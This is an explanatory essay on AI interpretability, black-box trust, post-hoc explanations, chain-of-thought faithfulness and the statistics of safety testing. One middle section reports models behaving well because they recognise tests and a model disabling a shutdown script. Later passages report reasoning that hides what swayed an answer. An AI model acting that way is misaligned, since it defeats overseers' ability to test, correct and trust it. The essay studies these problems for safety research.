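The list is readable but not necessarily fair. Its first rule predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, whatever his record, though a defence lawyer could at least see this and object. Even short models can be harder to read correctly than they seem. Suppose a decision tree checks a patient's age, then temperature, then oxygen level, and recommends admission for low oxygen on every branch. Someone who follows the path for one patient might think age mattered. *No silver bullet* (2023) argues that people who inspect interpretable models by eye can't count on finding explanations that are both correct and free of such irrelevant conditions, but that software can compute these explanations efficiently for decision trees and rule lists.

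Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images, but thinks designers can still build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. This approach has not extended to the largest language models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

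Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would forbid organisations to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder one would make anyone introducing a black box report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Because the stricter law applies only where performance is equal, it wouldn't force hospitals to accept less accurate diagnoses. It would take expert time, since someone would have to look for an interpretable alternative, and such models are often harder to build. The milder law would at least require whoever introduces the black box to do that search.

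### Treatments that nobody understands

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Some medical ethicists conclude that a general demand for interpretability would hold AI to a standard that medicine doesn't meet.

Their argument also limits how far Russell's comparison with bridges applies. An engineer's explanation of why a bridge will stand deserves trust because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. Medical theories are much less complete, and some convincing ones have left patients worse off than no theory would have. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. In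 another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often.

Doctors' judgement is also partly opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with three other illnesses often can't say exactly which past cases the adjustment is based on. And if a hospital picks a readable model that misses more tumours than an opaque one, the choice harms patients whose tumours the opaque model would have found.

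Defenders of interpretability reply that a model helps patients only through the doctors who use it. Suppose an opaque tool flags 90 of every 100 tumours, but doctors can't see why and dismiss a fifth of its correct warnings. They then act on 72. With an interpretable tool that flags 85, they would act on about 81 if they dismissed only one correct warning in twenty. Researchers have to measure whether doctors behave like this, so this defence of interpretability depends on outcome evidence.

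Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when people may trust an opaque system, called computational reliabilism. Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm to calculate doses of chemotherapy. Its staff are justified in believing a result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They can judge its reliability from four indicators:

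- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how someone built the model
- its history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to believe the explanation, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a serious objection to post-hoc explanation, but it has much less force against Rudin, who wants models that need no second program. Durán and Jongsma answer her by asking whether interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of using AI. The additive model's results suggest that they would not, at least for tables of medical data.

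The pneumonia network is a hard test for computational reliabilism. It would have passed validation, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. It had no history of use. Experts would have rejected the asthma rule immediately, but they couldn't see it in the network. Expert judgement, one of the four indicators, therefore sometimes depends on the transparency that the theory is supposed to do without. Durán and Jongsma partly allow for this by proposing transparency as a further indicator.

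They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may believe the prediction, but the algorithm's reliability doesn't determine which risk to take.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is, and that has correctly learned to expect severe cases in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may then overstate the danger to patients who live there. Some will have surgery they didn't need, and hardly anyone will notice, because once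 a tumour has been removed, no one can tell whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose this. They also point out that aspirin acts the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data.

### When a model can recognise a test

As Russell warned, a sufficiently capable AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bases a separate argument for understanding AI systems on this possibility in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

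Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant on a trellis, because developers don't write the model's mechanisms themselves. Training could therefore produce a tendency to deceive that nobody intended. Developers can look for this tendency by talking to the model, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei likens this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it.

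Tests reveal less about a model the more often it recognises them. A model might, for example, misbehave in half the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, each test has a 0.5% chance of catching it, and its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.995^1000, or less than 1%. If it recognises 99.99% of them, that chance rises to about 95%. If it recognises every test, it will pass however many are run. These figures assume that each test is an independent chance to catch the model, so they overstate the chance of catching it if all 1,000 tests share the same giveaway.

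This has already happened with a commercial model, in a mild form. According to Google DeepMind's essay, when Anthropic ran its standard alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become much better at noticing tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how Anthropic's researchers then intervened. They recorded the network's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference between the two from the network's activity as the model worked, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

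The 8% is an imprecise measure of how the model would behave in ordinary use. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true figure could be higher. Changing a network's internal activity can also have side effects, which DeepMind's team regards as a central difficulty with this kind of experiment. But the result shows that the perfect score on behaviour was wrong, and that examining the model's internal activity helped to correct it.

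Amodei wants interpretability to do this job routinely, as a kind of brain scan. He reasons that training for good behaviour may reward a model for merely appearing aligned, so developers need a check that the training hasn't influenced, just as they test models on data held out from training. He therefore advises them not to train models to look good on the scan, and not to consult it too often while adjusting a model, since each adjustment leaks a little information about the scan into the training.

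Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how very powerful and autonomous systems work. He opposes making such understanding a legal condition of deployment yet, because the methods are so immature that nobody could say what companies should have to do. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability. He admits that as of 2025 he had seen no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he hopes interpretability will supply such evidence if there is any to find. His company has a commercial interest in interpretability, since it plans to sell to industries that need explanations for decisions.

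### One layer of protection

Amodei is right that behaviour can mislead, but that doesn't mean inspecting a model's internals will be reliable. Anyone who rejects behavioural tests because they don't provide certainty should apply the same standard to interpretability, which doesn't currently meet it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but in 2025 it stopped making that its main goal. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. The tools for separating these concepts leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models also now work through long tasks with many steps, so there is far more to explain. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed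 Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

The team changed course because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, programs meant to break a network's activity into separate concepts that people can recognise. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first reducing their errors without knowing what smaller errors would be useful for. When it tried them on practical tasks, they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but usually did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

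Under the new approach, which the team calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers start with a safety problem and try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working on mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model complied every time. They had understood the behaviour well enough to predict what would change it, without decoding any of the network.

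Nanda describes interpretability as useful but "not a silver bullet". How much it adds to other layers of protection depends on whether it fails in different cases. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models, an internal check misses 30%, and the misses are independent, only 6% get past both. But if the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through and the check adds nothing. This is a good reason to follow Amodei's advice to keep the check separate from training, even for someone who doubts it will ever be very accurate.

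Some researchers think the pragmatic turn gives up too much. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones at practical tasks, the ones that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. A commenter on DeepMind's essay doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should continue with basic science. But a possible later breakthrough isn't evidence about the model a company wants to release today.

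### When results are enough

People can reasonably deploy a system that nobody understands if its track record comes from the conditions in which they will use it, they can detect its mistakes quickly, and the harm it can do in the meantime is limited.

A setting is stable if neither the world nor the system changes much between testing and use. Aspirin meets this condition better than an algorithm that its developer updates every month, because each update makes the earlier record less relevant. The system also has to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Finally, the record has to concern the decision that people will actually make, a condition the pneumonia models failed to meet.

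Feedback has to be frequent and cover every kind of mistake. A program's forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be fully checked the next day. A lender's model can be checked only in part, because rejected applicants never have the chance to repay. Feedback is also incomplete for Véliz and colleagues' cancer patients, because unnecessary surgery looks like successful treatment. In such cases someone has to create the missing feedback, for example by running a randomised trial.

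Bounded harm depends partly on how long a fault goes unnoticed:

people harmed = people assessed per day × rate of harmful errors × days until someone stops it

Suppose a tool harms one in every 500 people it assesses, and its users take 30 days to notice. In a clinic that sees 20 people a day, it will harm about one person before they notice. In a national service that sees 10,000 a day, it will harm about 600. A record that justifies using the tool in the clinic may therefore not justify using it in the national service. This calculation doesn't help if a single error could be catastrophic.

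When one of these conditions fails, the most useful substitute depends on the data. For a table of patient records or loan applications, developers can often build an interpretable model, and experts can check it for errors like the asthma rule before anyone is hurt. Nobody yet understands large language models that well. A company that wants to use one where mistakes are hard to see can restrict what the model is able to do, which limits the harm it can cause. If the company can't do that, good test results are not enough to justify deployment.

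## Do explanations tell the truth, and do they help the people who use them?

A provider that wants to keep an opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation to each output. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced the output. A faithful explanation may not be useful, since a doctor may read an accurate account of a prediction and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Researchers therefore test separately how explanations affect people's decisions.

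### How the main methods work

Suppose a bank's opaque model predicts a 70% chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, while its average prediction for all applicants is 20%. She has a low income, large debts and a previous default, and the bank refuses her.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains the prediction with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one for applicants like her:

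1. The software makes up thousands of applications by varying hers.
2. It runs the bank's model on each of them.
3. It gives each made-up application a weight that shrinks with its distance from hers.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few features, like the salary formula described earlier, to the bank model's predictions. The closest applications count most.

The numbers in that sum are the explanation. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used LIME on a credit model with this formula for the weights:

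weight = e^(−distance² / σ²)

An application at distance 2 gets a weight of 0.02 if σ is 1 and 0.37 if σ is 2, so the choice of σ can change the explanation. The explanation can also change from one run to the next, because the software makes up new applications at random each time.

Shapley values come from the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. Here the features take the place of the people, and the payoff is the 50 percentage points between the applicant's prediction and the average. The method needs to know what the model would predict, on average, from only some of the facts. SHAP, the usual software, estimates this by filling in the missing facts from other applicants. Suppose the results are:

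- no facts: 20%
- income only: 30%
- debts only: 24%
- default only: 40%
- income and debts: 44%
- income and default: 50%
- debts and default: 44%
- all three: 70%

A fact's contribution depends on the order in which the facts are added. Debts add 4 percentage points if they are added first (from 20% to 24%) but 20 if they are added last (from 50% to 70%). The Shapley value is a fact's average contribution over every possible order.

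| Order | Income adds | Debts add | Default adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, default | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Income, default, debts | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Debts, income, default | 20 | 4 | 26 |
| Debts, default, income | 26 | 4 | 20 |
| Default, income, debts | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Default, debts, income | 26 | 4 | 20 |
| **Average** | **17** | **11** | **22** |

The three averages add up to exactly 50, and this property is one of the attractions of Shapley values. The 11 points for debts are her debts' share of the gap between her prediction and the average applicant's, so paying off her debts wouldn't necessarily lower the prediction by 11 points. The amount of arithmetic also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Pratama and Tseng's credit model has 17 input columns, which gives 2^17, or 131,072, combinations of known and unknown facts for each applicant, so the software works from a sample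 of them.

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the decision: "You would have got the loan if you had asked for $8,000 instead of $12,000." To find one, software searches for the application closest to hers that the model would approve. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running the changed application, which makes a counterfactual easier to verify than a list of contributions. But a decision usually has many counterfactuals. She might also have got the loan with a higher income, or if she were ten years older, which she can't change. The bank chooses which counterfactual she sees, and that counterfactual may stop being true when the bank updates the model.

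For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

∂(score) / ∂(pixel)

or how much the score for "pneumonia", say, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM makes a similar calculation at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser heat map. Guided backpropagation works back through the network from the output to the pixels, discarding negative values on the way, and produces sharper outlines.

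### Does the explanation match the model?

A map that highlights the bird in a photograph may not reflect what the network has learned, since a program that only traces outlines would highlight the bird too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a map depends on that learning. The first replaces the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on it should change. The second compares maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

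Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the pattern of positive and negative pixels in its map was unrelated to the original, but the outline of the bird was still visible, so someone looking at the map might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

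Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model in some way. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the test used images containing several objects. The researchers knew which object determined the label in those images, but for ordinary images, researchers have no correct map to compare with.

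More recent tests look for inconsistencies in explanations of models that use tabular data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared pairs of models that predict about equally well, and checked whether LIME and SHAP correctly reflected how each pair responds when a feature changes. With either method, about 14% of the pairs to which the test applied failed it. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of sorting numerical features into bands. The explanations sometimes changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. In one condition, SHAP values typically shifted by about 5% of the total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the list. With five or more bands, LIME's shifts were no larger than the differences between two runs of LIME on the same case. The top three features never changed, so people can probably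 rely on the main reasons more than on the rest of the list.

Different methods can also give different reasons for the same decision. *PLEX* (2025) compared a new method with LIME on a program that detects emotions in sentences. The two methods ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. Pratama and Tseng compared overall rankings from SHAP and LIME for their credit model. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten features, but agreed so weakly on the order that the agreement could have been due to chance. Income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the others, which Pratama and Tseng also count as instability. That is weaker evidence, because a low income should raise the risk and a high one should lower it.

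LIME and Shapley values can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME describes how the model behaves near one applicant, while Shapley values divide up the gap between that applicant's score and the average score. But an applicant who gets one list of reasons has no way to know that another standard method would have produced a different list.

### A language model's written reasoning

Paragraphs are easier to read than lists of numbers, so some developers have a language model turn the numbers into a written explanation. Pratama and Tseng built a system like this and audited its output. In one case, the model wrote that three of the four main factors raised the applicant's risk, when the scores showed them lowering it. One case doesn't establish an error rate, and the language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They recommend checking the finished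 text against the scores instead of relying on careful instructions, and this is sensible for larger models too.

When a language model makes the decision itself, its written reasoning looks more promising as an explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and may need it to reach the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model picks C without the hint and B with it, the hint evidently changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

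Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Earlier research that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints about the user's opinion. These percentages depend on how the answers are classified, and three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers.

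Users who see only the final answer learn less about what influenced it than users who also see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither referred to it. The researchers found these references by searching for keywords, so some of the reasoning may have mentioned the hint without admitting its influence.

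Such hints are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, which are closer to real use. They changed one detail of an application, ran the model on both versions, and looked for details that shifted decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its stated reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in the first case but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second.

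Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when they belonged to a minority religion than when they belonged to a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, so someone who read its reasoning would rarely see what explained the difference. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that varying an application can change more than the intended detail, so the direction of a bias is less certain than its existence.

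Training a model to reason at length may help it disclose some influences on its answers but not others. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention misleading cues significantly more often than other models. But Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned biases in a reasoning model and a conventionally trained counterpart when they tested both on loan decisions.

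Written reasoning is still a useful source of hypotheses to test, as Google DeepMind's researchers found with Gemini and the shutdown script. A monitor can act on reasoning that describes a plan to cheat, but reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer.

### Do explanations stop people from accepting errors?

Automation bias can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

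Many people hope that explanations will help users notice such errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did two cases alone, then six with AI predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays as explanations.

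Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points this changed with each kind of help.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps offset about 2.3 points of the harm from the biased model. The 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or a small additional harm.

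Unfaithful heat maps are probably not the main reason for this result. One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a doctor can't tell from a bright patch over a bone that the model is estimating the patient's age.

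Saliency heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the more reliable. Without AI, the surgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy. AI predictions raised this to 87.7%, and adding the maps raised it to 88.5%, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant.

Defenders of interpretable models might reply that these doctors saw only post-hoc explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested models that people could read, in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some used a model with two features and others one with eight, and in each group some saw the numbers in the model's formula while others saw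 only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's predictions but no better at following them when they were right. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see this number corrected the error less than those who couldn't, apparently because they had too much to read.

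This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a transparent model to protect its users in individual cases. It is less relevant to the kind of inspection that exposed the asthma rule, where experts examined the whole model before using it on patients.

The best overall estimate of how much explanations help comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People who got AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got the same kind of predictions without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). That difference would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

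Even that may be too high, because Haag found an effect of 0.05, which wasn't statistically significant, in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effects of feature scores, similar examples and counterfactuals didn't differ significantly. An average can also hide opposite effects if explanations make people accept both good and bad advice more often.

Some encouraging studies can't detect this second effect. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them judge the advice.

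An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the AI's advice is correct. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which correct AI advice came with incorrect explanations. Participants learned flawed reasoning from the explanations and did worse on the task once they no longer had the AI's help.

### What has helped people catch errors

When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out that the overpriced apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The note was a warning about where to be careful, not an explanation of the model. In another of their experiments, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. That comparison is across separate experiments, so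 it is more suggestive than conclusive.

Explanations of the model have sometimes helped too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. They did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones when they also saw explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that when people and the AI had both misread a radiology report, seeing the reasons for the AI's wrong answer could lead people to the right one.

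A plausible reason for the mixed results is that an explanation helps most when the user can check it quickly against something independent. Suppose a program warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin and shows the sentence in the medical record that it relied on. If the sentence is about the patient's sister, a nurse can see that by reading it. A heat map that highlights a shadow on a lung scan gives a radiologist no such check, since she still has to decide whether the shadow is pneumonia.

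Experts can also trust misleading explanations. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which lay people trusted explanations that matched the model, while experts trusted explanations that matched what they already believed. Such experts might usefully reject a faithful explanation of a faulty model, but they might also accept an unfaithful explanation because it sounds medically sensible.

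*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about an AI's fairness in a parole experiment. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The measure combined agreement with right and wrong advice, so even a clear drop in agreement wouldn't have shown that people were catching more mistakes.

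### Debugging a model and contesting a decision

A developer can make good use of an explanation that would be unsafe to show a doctor. The developer has time to look at thousands of cases and can test a suspicion by changing the data and retraining the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. Researchers have used them to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. In robot learning, they removed harmful demonstrations and got leading results with 33% of the original data. A false lead wastes some of the developer's time. The worst fault in an explanation used this way is the one Adebayo and colleagues found, which is that it would look the same whatever the model had learned.

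The refused loan applicant can't retrain the model, so she needs an explanation that helps her challenge one decision. Pratama and Tseng note that in most jurisdictions she has some right to know the reason. If the explanation shows that a previous default counted heavily against her, and the default belongs to someone with the same name, she can ask the bank to correct its records. A counterfactual explanation could show her what to change before she applies again. Neither explanation would show whether the model treats people of her religion differently. To find that out, someone with access to the model has to run many pairs of applications through it, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

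She also has to rely on an explanation chosen by the bank, her opponent in the dispute. The bank could pick whichever method gives the more respectable reasons. It could even build a model to fool the method, since LIME and SHAP both test the model on artificial applications. Such a model could detect these and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. If an interpretable model would predict about as well, the bank could use it and show her the actual calculation, and she could check each number.

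## How much testing would show that a system is safe?

Explanations rarely stop people from accepting a wrong output, so the argument for deploying an opaque system usually depends on its test results. Even if the system never fails a test, the developer still has to estimate how often it might fail in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is

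(1 − *p*)^*n*

By convention, a tester rules out a failure rate if a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that *n* uses without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

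A diagnostic tool that gets 300 cases in a row right has shown an error rate below about 1%. A health service that used the tool on 100,000 patients a year could still see nearly 1,000 errors. A tool that is wrong about one patient in 200 would have a 22% chance of passing the same test.

Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards the limit. If the main danger is a missed tumour and only 30 of the 300 patients had a tumour, the limit is about 10%, because the other 270 provide no evidence about missed tumours. The rule of three also overstates the limit for very small trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 45% for five patients, compared with 60% from the rule.

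### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and 3/*p* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A car as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74%.

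A more forgiving test allows some deaths and checks whether the car's rate is lower than the human rate. The distance required is then

*n* = *r* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *r*))²

where *h* is the human rate and *r* is the car's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car better to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, a small improvement takes far more miles to demonstrate than a large one. Kalra and Paddock's results, in miles, are:

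| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

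Injuries and crashes are much easier to measure than deaths because they are more common, and robotaxi companies now drive enough to attempt some comparisons with human drivers. But a car could have fewer minor collisions than people do and still occasionally fail to see a pedestrian while driving fast. The human crash rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, so a company that reports every scrape may look worse than it is. Human drivers' death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than those of the next decade.

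Aircraft systems would need even more testing. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. George Pappas, who chaired a National Academies committee on machine learning, wants error rates of around one in a billion for safety-critical systems, but he says machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

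Running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote makes failure much rarer if the programs fail independently. If each fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point out that programmers can make the same mistakes, and that showing how rarely the programs fail together would take as much testing as before. Neural networks trained on the same data could share faults for a similar reason.

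### Evidence from before the test

The RAND calculation uses no prior knowledge about the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) lets the assessor include what she already knows about the car's design. For example, she might be 90% confident, before any road tests, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. To be cautious, she assumes that if it isn't, it is only slightly worse than a human driver, which would be hard to detect.

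She starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough. A car about as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while the much safer car is almost certain to do so. If the car covers that distance without a death, her odds therefore roughly double to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. If she starts only 10% confident, she needs 476 million miles without a death to reach the same confidence, more than in the RAND calculation.

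The assessor needs good evidence for her starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from using conventional methods to check simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Deaths during testing can quickly outweigh her starting confidence. After 43 deaths, the assessor who started at 90% would need 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim that the car's death rate is 20% below the human one, because so many deaths are hard to reconcile with a car 100 times safer than people. One of the researchers later wrote in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that people still claim great levels of safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

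### What breaks the calculation

All these figures assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that receives new software after 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the old miles still count in full. If she is 99% sure, she needs another 19 million miles, and if she is 80% sure, another 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because she had separate reasons to trust the old version, but trusts the new one only by comparison with it. The same figures apply if the car keeps its software but moves to another city.

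A test fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles a month, so if the software were updated monthly, there would be little evidence about any one version. The owner of a system may not control the updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications depend on language models that another company can change without notice.

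Distribution shift can make a test misleading even if the system never changes. Suppose a diagnostic tool misreads 0.1% of scans from new machines and 5% of scans from old ones. In a test of 300 scans, of which only 2% come from old machines, the tool has a 55% chance of making no errors. In a hospital where half the scans come from old machines, its error rate is about 2.6%, although a perfect score on the test would seem to rule out a rate above 1%. Thomas Dietterich, a member of Pappas's committee, told Frueh that developers often train systems on data collected as a by-product of ordinary business, away from the setting where people will use them. He wants data gathered to cover the real conditions, including changes in weather and lighting.

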